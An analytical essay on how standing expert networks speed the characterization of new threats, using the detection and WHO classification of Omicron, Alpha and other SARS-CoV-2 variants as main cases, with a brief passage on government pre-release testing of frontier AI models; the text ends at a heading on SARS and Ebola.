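# Standing expert networks and the fast assessment of new threats, from viruses to frontier AI

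## What a standing expert network is, and how to test whether it matters

A standing expert network is a group of specialists in several organisations who are already linked by agreements, shared data and practice when an emergency begins. Examples include laboratories that pool virus sequences, teams that handle reports of software flaws, and national centres that watch for reactor accidents. In the first days, these networks mostly do threat characterization, which means working out what a new threat is, how severe it is and whom it affects. The US and UK governments now test the most capable AI systems, and comparing this testing with the older networks could show what it still lacks.

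In mid-August 2023, virologists in Israel and then Denmark posted a few heavily mutated coronavirus sequences on social media. Within the same week, an advisory group of the World Health Organization (WHO) classed the variant as one to monitor, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds BA.2.86 to SARS-CoV-2 variant monitoring list*. WHO explained in its 17 August bulletin, reproduced in TheCable's *WHO ‘monitoring’ new COVID variant detected in three countries* (2023), that the variant had more than 30 mutations in the gene for the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. WHO knew of four sequences at the time.

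Four sequences are very little to go on. They sufficed because laboratories in both countries were already sequencing patients' samples, because the virologists could count on readers who understood why thirty mutations mattered, and because WHO had both an advisory group that could reach a view within the week and a ladder of classes on which to place the variant. The ladder runs from variant under monitoring through variant of interest to variant of concern, WHO's highest class, which it gives on stated criteria. (It had moved another variant, EG.5, up from the bottom rung eight days earlier.)

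WHO called the impact of the mutations "presently unknown", according to The Malaysian Insight's *WHO, US health authorities tracking new Covid-19 variant* (2023). Six days later, *Update on variant of interest EG.5 and variant under surveillance BA.2.86* (2023), from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, reported no evidence of a significant change in public health impact. So in the first days the network produced a shared statement that the variant deserved watching, with the reasons and an acknowledgement of how little anyone knew.

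### Characterization, as distinct from detection and response

Characterization comes after detecting a threat and before responding to it. WHO similarly separates risk assessment from risk management and risk communication. Under WHO's *User manual for the Member State Rapid Risk Assessment (MS-RRA) tool*, a team considers the hazard, people's exposure to it and the context, including how well local services could cope. It uses these to estimate likelihood and impact, then records what it doesn't know and how confident it is. For BA.2.86, the team had a fair amount of information on the hazard but almost none on exposure or context.

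Characterization overlaps with both detection and response. WHO's *User manual for the Quick and Immediate Risk Assessment (QIRA) algorithm* describes a faster procedure that assessors may use before anyone has fully verified the event, so characterization can start while detection is still going on. The overlap with response causes more trouble, because people who measure speed tend to wrongly count characterization as response. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, examined 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda against a target of seven days to detect an event, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete seven early response actions. Two of those actions are characterization on any reasonable reading: confirming the cause in a laboratory, and analysing burden,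 severity and risk factors to make a first risk assessment. The median time to complete all seven was 8 days, but that figure doesn't show how long characterization took.

### The six parts

A judgement like the one on BA.2.86 draws on six things that somebody has to set up in advance.

- Sensing is routine observation that would pick up a new threat without anyone looking for that threat in particular, such as the sequencing of patients' samples or radiation monitors around a power plant. Without it, the threat stays invisible until the damage is large enough to notice.
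- Shared data means a common store, in a common format, to which members contribute in ordinary times. Without it, several organisations each hold one odd observation and nobody can see that the observations belong together.
- Agreed access means terms, settled beforehand, on which assessors can examine the thing itself: the virus sample, the source code, the reactor site. Without such terms, negotiation eats the first days.
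- Named and practised people are specialists who know that they will get the call and who have worked or trained together. Without them, strangers have to learn one another's habits in the middle of an emergency.
- Authority to convene and judge belongs to a body whose summons the others answer and whose verdict they accept as the working one. Without it, several verdicts circulate, or none does.
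- A common scale is a fixed set of classes with stated criteria. Without one, "serious" means one thing in one ministry and something else across the border.

The six parts are listed separately because a network can have five of them and still stall without the sixth, though the list could be divided differently. Shared data and agreed access overlap, since a virus sequence in an open database needs no further permission, and a respected body can sometimes devise a scale on the spot.

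### Three dates

Three dates can be used to compare how quickly viruses, software flaws and reactor accidents are assessed. The first signal is the date when anyone first recorded an observation of the threat, whether or not they understood it. The first shared report is the date when word of it first reached someone outside the body that discovered it. This need not be the public; for software flaws, it is usually the company that can fix them. The first agreed judgement is the date when a body with authority to judge, or several organisations together, first stated what the threat was and how seriously to take it.

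For BA.2.86, Africa CDC's *Communique on SARS-CoV-2 BA.2.86 sub-variant* (2023) traces the first case to a Danish specimen dated 24 July. The first signal, a laboratory reading the odd sequence, therefore came between that day and the mid-August posts that were the first shared report. WHO dates the first agreed judgement to 17 August, and Africa CDC dates it to 18 August. Differences of a day or so are normal in this kind of dating, and no conclusion should depend on them.

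Epidemiologists already measure similar delays. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) dated the milestones of 347 outbreaks. The median delay from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery, 32 to public communication, 36 to laboratory confirmation and 49 to a WHO report, which is the closest thing in the data to an agreed judgement.

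The dates have to stay separate because the delays between them can change in opposite directions. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* reports that the region's median time to detection fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 days in 2019, while its median time to notification rose from 1 day to 4. A single figure for total delay would have shown an improvement and hidden the slower notification.

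The clock starts at the first signal, so a network that detects threats late can still score well. A disease can spread unnoticed for months and then be assessed quickly. Where the true start of a threat is known, it should be reported alongside the three dates. Speed is also only a proxy for the outcomes people care about. *An analysis of One Health timeliness metrics across multisectoral public health emergencies* (a study of Uganda) acknowledges this. It found that Uganda detected and notified outbreaks faster than the wider African region in 2018, yet its outbreaks lasted longer. Different definitions of when an outbreak ends may explain part of the difference, but the link between speed and outcomes remains an assumption.

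### The claim in its strong form and in two weaker ones

The strong claim is that a standing expert network is necessary for fast assessment, meaning that no new threat gets a first agreed judgement within days of its first signal unless a network for that kind of threat existed before the signal. Fourteen days is a reasonable cutoff for "within days", though a case that lands on day thirteen or day sixteen shouldn't carry much weight either way. Even if the claim is true, networks could still often fail to produce a judgement that quickly.

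"Existed" also needs a definition. If a network must have all six parts in place to count, the claim is probably already false, because few emergencies begin with all of them ready. If any one part is enough, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, because some laboratory or phone list almost always exists. It is more sensible to record which parts were in place before the first signal, and to check whether a fast judgement was ever made without a given part.

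Two weaker claims are often given the same name. One is that a network makes assessment faster, so that, other things equal, the average time from first signal to first agreed judgement is shorter where a network exists. The other is that a network makes assessment more reliable, meaning that its judgements need reversing less often, however long they take. Either could be true without the other. A network that insists on consensus might be slower than a lone expert but right more often, while a network that acts on four sequences risks being faster but wrong more often.

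Research on disasters gives some support to the weaker claims and less to the strong one. Petrescu-Prahova and Butts (2008), in *Emergent Coordinators in the World Trade Center Disaster*, analysed responders' radio communications during the attack of 11 September 2001. The great majority of the people who ended up coordinating others had no formal coordinating role, but people who did have one were substantially more likely to become coordinators. If assessment works the same way, prior structure helps but isn't strictly necessary. That assumption is very uncertain, because directing a rescue in its first hours differs from judging an unfamiliar pathogen.

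On reliability, the Northwest Fire Science Consortium's *Communication Under Fire* (2016) summarises a study by Nowell and Steelman of three wildfires in the western United States. Responders who knew one another beforehand communicated more often and reported fewer problems. Communication was worst between strangers with similar jobs or affiliations, worse even than between strangers with neither in common. The brief suggests this is because people in the same line of work assume too much about each other. If that is right, calling in well-qualified strangers is a poor substitute for practising together beforehand. The study measured communication, though, not whether anyone's assessment was correct.

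### Why a list of successes proves little

The quick assessment of the Omicron variant in 2021 is an obvious example to cite for the strong claim, and others could be added. The political scientist Geddes explained the problem with such a list in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars of economic growth had concentrated on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and kept organised labour under tight control, and many concluded that the control contributed to the growth. Geddes scored a much larger set of developing countries on a four-point scale of labour repression, and the relationship disappeared. The slope was slightly negative, and repression accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in growth. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. She concluded that studies of successes are good for finding plausible causes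 but cannot by themselves test them.

The strong claim, that a network is necessary for fast assessment, is a partial exception to her rule, because the way to test it is to look at fast assessments and search for one made without a network. A single clear example would refute the claim, and a random sample of fast assessments that all had networks would support it. But famous cases aren't a random sample. People remember them partly because an organised network handled them and wrote them up, and a quick, correct assessment by three people who happened to work near each other probably leaves less of a record. Even if every fast case had a network, the slow ones might have had networks too.

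Wealth and competence also complicate the comparison. Countries with good networks tend to have good hospitals, laboratories and internet connections, any of which might explain the speed. Kluberg and colleagues sorted outbreaks by how far each country had moved between 1990 and 2013 in the rankings of the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income. The median time to discovery was 5 days in the countries that had climbed most and 26 days in those that had fallen most.

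Some threats are also easier to detect and respond to. Within the same five countries, Bochner and colleagues found a median detection time of 1 day for foodborne and waterborne outbreaks and 38 days for diseases spread by insects and similar carriers. Six of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever met the whole 7-1-7 target, but none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases did. The countries hand-picked these events, so the exact figures don't generalise, but differences this large could easily hide the effect of a network.

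### What would count as evidence

The most direct test compares one field before and after somebody built a network, but other changes in the same period can make the result hard to interpret. The revised International Health Regulations, the treaty that obliges states to maintain surveillance and report dangerous outbreaks, took effect in June 2007. Kluberg and colleagues found that an undiscovered outbreak was 1.84 times as likely to come to light at any given moment after that date as before it. But when they tried other dividing years, the improvement was largest at 2005 (a ratio of 2.01), two years before the treaty took effect. Public communication showed no significant change between the periods before and after the 2007 date. The new rules may have contributed to faster discovery, but online reporting was also growing in those years, and governments were still reacting to the SARS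 epidemic of 2003.

Comparing outcomes before and after a network's founding can also mislead, because governments tend to build networks just after a disaster. The "before" period then ends on an unusually bad year, and almost any "after" period will look better. Geddes describes the reverse problem in a study of Chilean inflation that ended in 1961, after two unusually low years. The drop looked like a lasting change, but later years showed that it was not.

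The comparison also needs emergencies for which no network was ready, such as SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014. If these always took weeks or months to assess, the evidence is consistent with the strong claim. If people who had never worked together reached a sound verdict on one of them in days, the strong claim is false, and the remaining question is whether standing networks make assessment faster.

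Networks that existed and failed are at least as informative, since they show whether the parts make a difference when present. Although the revised treaty had been in effect for five years when Middle East respiratory syndrome emerged in 2012, Kluberg and colleagues put the delay between the first patient's visit to a doctor and the first announcement at about three months, because no laboratory test could give a definitive diagnosis. Other failures are less visible. *Use of a pathogen X tabletop exercise to assess the operational response* reports that when a standing research network for emerging diseases rehearsed an outbreak of an invented pathogen in August 2022, the players identified partnerships and familiarity with the network's own tools as things to strengthen.

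The best data would cover every event, fast or slow. Thailand has come close for outbreaks. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers all 1,435 events that met the national criteria between January 2024 and June 2025, half of which hit all three targets. A handful of case histories can't match that coverage, but they can refute the strong claim and show which missing part caused delays.

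### Frontier models and government testing

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The threat to characterize is often an ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, whose extent becomes clear only when somebody tests for it. Some tests are benchmarks, or standardised sets of questions or tasks. The 600-question chemistry benchmark in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* bears on "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. Two government bodies run their own tests: the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes as industry's main contact in government for testing. The US centre was called CAISI until autumn 2026.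 In May 2026 Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported agreements for pre-release evaluation, under which the centre can examine models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before the public gets them. The framework for testing models' hacking ability that the White House completed in August 2026 is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. This limits the comparison of government testing to car crash tests in El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, because the US government's safety standards for cars are binding. Any laboratory with a patient's swab can sequence a virus, but outsiders can examine most frontier models only on terms the developer accepts. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are the exception.

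## Sequencing networks and WHO's variant group

Being able to sequence swabs helps little unless they arrive from many places every week and somebody compares the results. South Africa began setting up such a system in the first months of the pandemic. Its network found the Omicron variant in November 2021, and WHO's variant group classified it within days. Two cases from a year earlier were slower, and comparing them with Omicron shows what had changed.

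### From the clinic to the sequencer

*A genomics network established to respond rapidly to public health threats* (Msomi, Mlisana and colleagues, 2020) dates the Network for Genomic Surveillance in South Africa (NGS-SA) to May 2020, while the government dates it to June. The network's founders wanted to sequence at least 10,000 coronavirus genomes, close to where the samples were taken and on whatever make of machine a laboratory had. They also planned to analyse the data locally, share it quickly, write timely reports for policy makers, and train scientists and health workers.

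Bhiman and Moore (2022), in *Leveraging South African HIV research to define SARS‐CoV‐2 immunity*, count eight leaders of the new network, seven of whom had worked on HIV. More than 4.8 million people in South Africa take antiretroviral drugs, and laboratories there had long sequenced HIV to watch for drug resistance. The network was new in 2020, but the skills, the machines and many of the working relationships were older. This makes it hard to say when a network begins to exist, and it probably explains how a few grants could produce a working one in a couple of months.

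The members were the National Institute for Communicable Diseases (NICD), the country's public health institute; the National Health Laboratory Service, which runs the public laboratories; and half a dozen universities. One of these, the University of KwaZulu-Natal, hosted KRISP, a sequencing centre that had opened in 2017. Private diagnostic companies joined later and proved very important.

Public and private laboratories first tested patients' swabs with ordinary PCR, which detects the virus by copying short target stretches of its genes. Each week the laboratories sent a random selection of leftover positive material, either spare swab fluid or extracted genetic material, to one of the sequencing hubs. There were four hubs at the start, in Durban, Cape Town, Bloemfontein and Johannesburg, and seven by late 2021. Viana, Moyo and colleagues (2022) report in *Rapid epidemic expansion of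 the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* that ethics committees had approved the arrangement beforehand and waived individual consent. The hubs therefore did not have to negotiate for unusual samples when they turned up.

By December 2021 South Africa had published about 24,000 genomes, over 41 per cent of Africa's total but only about 0.8 per cent of the country's confirmed cases, according to Adepoju (2021), in *Why South Africa keeps detecting COVID-19 variants like omicron*. The United States had sequenced nearly 4 per cent of its cases and Iceland 54 per cent. To make up for its small sample, South Africa's network sampled at random and aimed to cover all provinces. Some modelling supports that choice. *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments* (Attar Cohen, Mesfin and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which adding sampling sites tracked changes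 in a variant's share better than sequencing more samples nationwide. It also cites an estimate that a country sequencing 0.5 per cent of detected cases, with a 21-day turnaround, has only about a 20 per cent chance of catching a new variant among its first 100 cases. Random sequencing alone would probably not have found Omicron as early as South Africa did.

The money was modest and came mostly from the state. The South African Government's *Statement by the Minister of Higher Education, Science and Innovation* puts the initial grant of April 2020 at about R10 million. In December 2020, when the scientists had finished 2,800 of their planned 10,000 genomes, the minister promised R25 million (under two million US dollars at the time) of the R45 million they needed for the rest. In April 2021, SAnews' *Government allocates more for research on health threats* reported a further R25 million.

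### GISAID and its terms

The hubs sent their finished genomes to GISAID, the Global Initiative on Sharing All Influenza Data. This database began in 2008 with influenza sequences and added coronavirus sequences from early 2020. Each entry holds a genome and details such as the place and date of sample collection. Attar Cohen and colleagues count 14,502 influenza sequences from human samples for 2020, compared with more than 15.8 million coronavirus sequences from 216 countries and territories by the end of June 2023.

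Users can read the data for free, but they must register under their own names and accept terms that require them to credit the laboratories behind a sequence, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the data on. The terms exist because some governments had been withholding bird flu sequences, fearing that foreign scientists would publish research based on them first.

Many scientists dislike this arrangement. Early in 2021, several hundred of them signed an open letter asking laboratories to deposit coronavirus genomes in fully open databases as well, because GISAID's ban on redistribution makes it harder to publish analyses that others can rerun. Defenders reply that laboratories in poorer countries upload before publishing because the terms protect them. The dispute intensified in March 2023, when GISAID suspended the accounts of several scientists who had analysed sequences from the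 Wuhan market that Chinese researchers had briefly made visible. GISAID accused the scientists of breaking its terms, which they denied.

Both sides have a point, and the Omicron case doesn't settle the dispute, but it does show why a shared database is useful. For a few days in November 2021, laboratories in three places each had a handful of unusual genomes, and they found out about one another through GISAID.

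### Omicron, from a missing test result to a classification

In the month before mid-November 2021, South Africa recorded only 100 to 200 new cases a day. On the afternoon of 4 November, Alicia Vermeulen, a junior scientist at Lancet Laboratories, a large private diagnostic company, noticed that a single positive PCR test had failed to detect one of its target genes, and she told her manager, according to BusinessTech's *How South African scientists discovered the troubling omicron variant*. Lister and McKenzie's *How South African scientists discovered Omicron* reports that the company's Johannesburg laboratory saw the same thing a few days later. Wastewater monitoring around Pretoria also detected a sharp rise in virus at about this time.

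The missing gene was already familiar from the Alpha variant, which had swept through Britain the winter before. Alpha has a small deletion in the spike gene that makes TaqPath, a widely used test kit, miss one of its three targets while still detecting the other two. But the NICD's scientists hadn't seen Alpha in South Africa since August, so a growing share of tests with this gap pointed to something new. This evidence came from tests that laboratories were already running, without any sequencing.

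Lancet Laboratories alerted the NICD on 15 November, which was easy because private companies now belonged to the network. Raquel Viana, the company's head of science, then had eight samples from 14 to 16 November sequenced. On Friday 19 November she found that all eight carried a large number of mutations, and she called Daniel Amoako, a sequencing specialist at the NICD. Cocks (2021) reports in *How South African scientists spotted the Omicron COVID variant* that both at first suspected a mistake. Their suspicion was reasonable, since Viana and colleagues report that several of the early genomes contained errors typical of one type of sequencing machine, and that they had to reassemble the raw data with different software to remove them.

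Amoako's team spent the weekend retesting the eight samples. This is probably why the NICD gives 22 November as the date of detection in Politicsweb's *Frequently asked questions*, while Viana and colleagues give the 19th. Further sequencing found the same variant in 29 of 32 routine samples from across Gauteng province.

Meanwhile, a laboratory in Gaborone, less than 360 kilometres from Pretoria, had independently reached the same point. Sikhulile Moyo's team at the Botswana Harvard AIDS Institute sampled daily and sequenced weekly, according to the Fogarty International Center. On 17 and 18 November, in its regular weekly run, it sequenced four samples collected on the 11th from foreign visitors on a diplomatic mission. The team searched the international databases, found nothing similar, and told Botswana's health ministry on 22 November. It uploaded the genomes to GISAID on the 23rd.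 Later that day, South Africa posted six sequences and Hong Kong posted one, from a man in quarantine after a trip to South Africa.

Anne von Gottberg of the NICD told Adepoju that, thanks to Botswana, her colleagues knew the sequences weren't an error. This confirmation is the most specific benefit of a shared database in the episode. A second run in the same laboratory can repeat a mistake, but an independent laboratory in another country is unlikely to report the same thirty-odd mutations by error.

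The remaining steps followed established arrangements. Tulio de Oliveira, the network's director, convened its members on 23 November, and they rapidly sequenced more samples from Gauteng. Within a week they had over 200 genomes from three other provinces. On 24 November the scientists who maintain Pango, the standard naming scheme for coronavirus lineages, named the new lineage B.1.1.529. The same day, the NICD and the health department reported it to WHO through the International Health Regulations' reporting channel. South Africa announced the finding to the press on 25 November. On 26 November WHO's variant group met, and WHO classified the lineage as a variant of concern and named it Omicron.

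The dates of the first signal and first shared report depend on what counts as the first observation. If Vermeulen's odd test was Omicron, the first signal was on 4 November and the first shared report was Lancet's alert of 15 November. The first agreed judgement came on 26 November, 22 days after the signal and past the fourteen-day cutoff. But the earliest specimen with a confirmed Omicron genome dates from 8 November, so nobody can be sure about that test. Counting only genomes, the first signal was the Gaborone run of 17 to 18 November, the first shared report was Viana's call on the 19th, and the judgement came eight or nine days after the signal. The genome dates are probably better for comparison with other cases, because a single missing target on a PCR test is very weak evidence. Still, saying that "Omicron took a week" omits the fortnight before the Gaborone run, when there was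 already a clue.

All six parts were in place before either starting date. Random sampling and PCR testing provided the sensing, GISAID held the shared data, and standing approvals gave access to leftover swabs. The people had been working together since 2020 and had already handled one dangerous variant. WHO's group had the authority to judge variants and a published scale for doing so. This is consistent with the strong claim, but because all six parts were present, it's impossible to tell which one the speed depended on.

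Luck also helped the network detect Omicron. The deletion that revealed the variant is found in BA.1, the branch that spread first. A sister branch, BA.2, was already in Pretoria by 17 November and mostly lacks the deletion. If BA.2 had spread first, the TaqPath gap would not have appeared and the network would have had to rely on its 0.8 per cent.

### WHO's variant group and its criteria

WHO set up a working group on the evolution of the coronavirus in June 2020. In November 2021, the month Omicron was first reported, the group became a formal committee, the Technical Advisory Group on Virus Evolution (TAG-VE). Its members are independent experts who advise WHO, which then designates variants. They reach consensus by the Delphi method, giving their views in rounds and revising them after seeing what the others think.

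The group could meet two days after South Africa's report because it already convened regularly and the sequences were already available to everyone on GISAID. WHO staff, outside experts and public health bodies were also already sharing preliminary findings with one another between meetings, as Attar Cohen and colleagues describe.

Some of the people who had found the variant were also close to the group. *An early warning system for emerging SARS-CoV-2 variants* (Subissi, von Gottberg and colleagues, 2022), a paper on WHO's work on variants, lists von Gottberg, de Oliveira, Jinal Bhiman of the NICD and Simani Gaseitsiwe of Moyo's institute among its co-authors. Co-authorship doesn't establish that they were members of the group. If they did sit in it in November 2021, that would have saved time, since nobody needed to explain the data to strangers, but it would also have made the verdict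 somewhat less independent.

WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021) set out the criteria in force that day. They work in two steps.

- A variant of interest has genetic changes that scientists know or expect to affect how the virus behaves, for instance how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people, or whether it escapes immunity, tests or treatments. It must also be spreading significantly in communities or causing clusters in several countries, with a growing share of a growing number of cases, or else show some other epidemiological effect that suggests a new risk to global health.
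- A variant of concern meets that definition and, when compared with other variants, also shows at least one of three changes on a scale that matters globally. Either it spreads more easily or the epidemic has changed for the worse, or it causes more severe or different disease, or public health measures, tests, vaccines or treatments work less well against it.

Because these definitions list alternative criteria joined by "or", the group could act before anyone had measured the transmissibility of B.1.1.529, its severity or its effect on vaccines. By 26 November 2021 scientists had found the variant in South Africa, Botswana and one traveller in Hong Kong, which is thin support for clusters in several countries. The group relied on the criterion of a detrimental change in the epidemiology of COVID-19. That choice was defensible because cases were rising steeply, the PCR gap suggested that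 the variant was displacing others faster than in earlier surges, and early data hinted at more reinfections. If the definition had required proof of higher transmissibility, WHO would have had to wait for weeks.

### What the group left open

Two days after the classification, WHO's *Update on Omicron* (2021) reported that it was not yet clear whether Omicron spread more easily than Delta, then the dominant variant, or whether it caused worse disease. Hospital admissions were rising in South Africa, but this might reflect more infections, and many early cases were university students, who tend to have mild illness. WHO expected to need days to several weeks to determine its severity. It was confident about only a few things, such as that PCR tests still worked and that corticosteroids would still help severely ill patients.

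A possible "growth advantage" on the 26th is consistent with an open question about transmissibility on the 28th, because a variant can outgrow its rival either by passing more easily from person to person or by infecting people whose immunity from earlier infection or vaccination protects them from the rival. Viana and colleagues later estimated that in Gauteng Omicron grew faster than Delta by 0.24 per day (95 per cent interval 0.16 to 0.33). At that rate, Omicron cases multiplied about 5.4 times relative to Delta cases every week ($e^{0.24 \times 7} \approx 5.4$).

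They then asked how much immune escape would be needed to produce that figure. If 40 per cent of people were protected against Delta, escape alone couldn't explain it, and Omicron would also have to be more transmissible. At 60 per cent, escape would have to be very high to explain it alone. At 80 per cent, escaping a quarter to a half of existing immunity would be enough. Antibody surveys suggested that protection in South Africa was above 60 per cent, so the team concluded that partial escape was a major driver and that transmissibility might have risen or fallen. They also warned that early data could exaggerate the growth rate, because laboratories had deliberately sequenced samples with the PCR gap and because one or two superspreading events can dominate when cases are few. Even with hundreds of genomes and several more weeks, they could not fully answer a question that WHO had left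 open on 28 November.

The classification held up. Omicron had reached 87 countries by 16 December, and Attar Cohen and colleagues attribute at least 508 million reported cases and 1.7 million deaths by June 2023 to its descendants. They explain the deaths by the number of infections, since the disease was not more severe. In South Africa, Bhiman and Moore's figures imply roughly 14 recorded deaths per 1,000 recorded infections in the Omicron wave, about half the rate of the Delta wave, though by then many more people had some immunity. If the group had guessed at severity on 26 November, its guess might well have been too high.

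South Africa had already made a doubtful decision after a fast and accurate laboratory finding. After the network identified the Beta variant in late 2020, Bhiman and Moore's laboratory tested it against blood from people who had recovered from earlier infections. Within six weeks it had shown that plasma from 48 per cent of them could not neutralise Beta at all. A trial then found that the AstraZeneca vaccine was only 10.4 per cent effective at preventing infection with Beta, and the government halted the rollout days after the doses arrived. The trial's participants were mostly young, so it could not measure protection against severe disease, which the vaccine turned out to provide. Bhiman and Moore call the decision an unfortunate setback. The network had characterized the variant correctly, but its first results covered less than the government needed to know.

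### COG-UK and the slower case of Alpha

Britain had a sequencing network before South Africa did, and the founders of the South African network named it as a model. The COVID-19 Genomics UK Consortium (COG-UK) started in March 2020 with about £20 million from the government, its research funders and the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a large genome centre near Cambridge. The consortium's partners were the Sanger Institute, a group of universities, the National Health Service and the public health agencies of the four UK nations, so it included both the people who sequenced the genomes and the people who investigated outbreaks.

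Yet the Alpha variant took much longer to assess. The earliest specimens date from September 2020, as *Informing the pandemic response* also reports, and the first came from Kent on the 20th. Scientists sequenced it in the following weeks, and the result sat in the database among thousands of others. In late November, with England in lockdown, infections kept rising in Kent while they fell elsewhere, and Public Health England started to investigate. By early December, its staff and COG-UK's scientists had linked the rise to one unusual lineage. The first report to WHO, the closest equivalent to a first shared report, came on 14 December, and Public Health England classed Alpha as a variant of concern on the 18th.

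That is 89 days from first specimen to judgement, compared with 18 for Omicron. Almost all of the difference was in how long it took to notice the lineage. Once Public Health England had connected it to the rise in cases, reaching a judgement took about ten days, close to Omicron's eight or nine. Sensing, shared data, access and practised people were all in place, but there was no common scale, because WHO did not publish its working definitions of variants until February 2021. Public Health England largely got round this by creating its own categories.

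The South African network's record from that winter is similar. A surge in the Eastern Cape in late November 2020 led it to concentrate sequencing there, which uncovered Beta. The variant's mutations were already present in samples from mid-October, about two months before the government announced the finding on 18 December. A year later, with the same leaders and many of the same laboratories, the equivalent delay was under three weeks.

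Practice probably helped, but Omicron was also easier to detect than Alpha for reasons that no network created. Laboratories had learned from Alpha what a missing target could mean. Delta lacks the deletion that causes a missing target, so by the time Omicron appeared that result had become rare and stood out. Omicron also arrived when cases were very low, and it spread so fast that its effect on test results was obvious within days. Alpha grew more slowly among many other cases, and it went unnoticed for two months despite a large British database.

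### The price of reporting first

The announcement of 25 November 2021 caused markets to fall and set off a wave of flight bans. Britain, the United States and Israel were among the countries that restricted travellers from southern Africa. The variant had already spread beyond the region. The Dutch health institute later found it in a sample from 19 November, the day Viana first saw her eight genomes, and Scotland reported cases with no travel link. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Moyo found the reaction disturbing, since other countries closed themselves off from Botswana and its neighbours even though the variant was elsewhere too.

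Nobody knew whether Omicron came from the region, either. Viana and colleagues estimate that the common ancestor of the genomes they analysed existed around 9 October, and they caution that their maps of its spread do not show that it originated in Gauteng. Michael Marks of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine told Adepoju that it might have arisen somewhere with weaker surveillance than the countries the bans targeted.

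Amoako told Cocks that he got angry messages telling him to stop looking for variants, and Wolfgang Preiser, a virologist at Stellenbosch University, received hate mail. Preiser feared that other governments would learn to hide findings, "or rather, just not to look". Seven South African scientists similarly warned in *The Lancet* that the stigma could make countries less willing to share. Attar Cohen and colleagues at WHO acknowledge that early reporting had "negative repercussions" for South Africa's economy. Dozens of countries had likewise barred travellers from Britain a year earlier, within days of the announcement about Alpha.

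It is harder to say whether the penalty deters anyone. South Africa kept sharing genomes while bans were in force, and by 1 December 2021 it had supplied 172 of the 308 Omicron genomes on GISAID analysed in *Update 01-Dec-2021* (Korber, Theiler and colleagues, 2021), from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. But a country could quietly decide to sequence less without anyone knowing, so the absence of open withdrawals is weak evidence that the penalty has no effect. Countries also had ordinary reasons to cut back after Omicron, which would hide any deterrent effect.

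None of the six parts deals with this problem. A network with good sensors and a respected committee can still depend on members reporting findings that will cost them money. The International Health Regulations oblige governments to report, but can't oblige anyone to sequence.

### The networks in 2025 and 2026

Many countries had already dropped routine testing of mild cases by 2023, and home tests leave labs no samples to sequence. Even in the first two years of the pandemic, 78 per cent of high-income countries but only 42 per cent of low- and middle-income ones sequenced more than 0.5 per cent of their cases. Attar Cohen and colleagues warned that the next severe variant might not be noticed until hospitals filled up. To compensate, WHO assembled experts from 25 countries to send the variant group near-real-time data, and promoted wastewater sequencing, which still works when few people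 take tests.

NGS-SA survived by widening its work. The World Bank (2025) reported that the network had extended its sequencing to malaria, cholera and influenza. The bank's project supported the sequencing of more than 10,000 coronavirus genomes, of which laboratories uploaded 4,277 to GISAID. A March 2025 plan listed by WHO would equip all seven laboratories to sequence influenza, especially dangerous bird flu, and to track drug-resistant infections.

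The network's money increasingly comes from abroad in small project grants, and much of it goes to the Centre for Epidemic Response and Innovation (CERI) at Stellenbosch University, one of the network's main laboratories. A new phase of German and EU support began on 24 June 2025, according to Daily News' *Strengthening pandemic readiness* (2025). It was worth R9 million, and Stellenbosch University puts the partnership's total at R12 million, about half of what the South African government promised in December 2020 for a single year. KRISP's *Top Genomics Labs partner with UK Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office* reports that CERI and the Sanger Institute together received about R8.7 million from the British government in February 2025. Such grants can keep skilled people employed and machines running, but they are a shaky basis for weekly random sampling, which has to continue through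 the years when it finds nothing.

WHO's group has lasted better. WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on Virus Evolution (TAG-VE)* describes how WHO later extended the committee's work beyond the coronavirus to other viruses that could cause epidemics, beginning with MERS, monkeypox and dengue. The committee now has a balance of specialists in particular viruses and people with cross-cutting expertise. It still works on the coronavirus, and in May 2026 it supplied evidence on the virus's genetic evolution to the WHO panel that advises on vaccine composition, according to WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines*.

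WHO's criteria have changed as well. Under the later version, which *Perspective Overview of Changing Population Immunity to COVID-19* sets out, a variant of concern must cause a harmful change in disease severity, strain health systems so much that major public health measures are needed, or significantly weaken vaccine protection against severe disease. On 26 November 2021 nobody could have shown any of these for Omicron. The new criteria make sense for a population with widespread immunity, where WHO would otherwise issue an alert for every new branch of the virus. But a future variant like Omicron would probably start one or two classes lower, and governments that wait for the top class before they act would lose the time that the committee saved in 2021.

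Software may recover some of that time. *In silico genomic surveillance by CoVerage* describes a system that screens GISAID's data country by country and flags lineages whose share is growing unusually fast, along with changes that might help them evade immunity. On past variants, its flags came almost three months before WHO's designations. The comparison slightly overstates its advantage, because flagging a possible variant of interest is a much weaker claim than an expert committee's verdict. The lead also can't have been nearly that long for Omicron, which WHO classified three days after the first upload. The gain is more plausible for cases like Alpha, whose genomes were available for weeks before anyone recognized their significance. Because the software uses the same database as everyone else, it also depends on laboratories that keep sequencing and governments that let them share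 the results.

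## SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2014: emergencies that met no ready network

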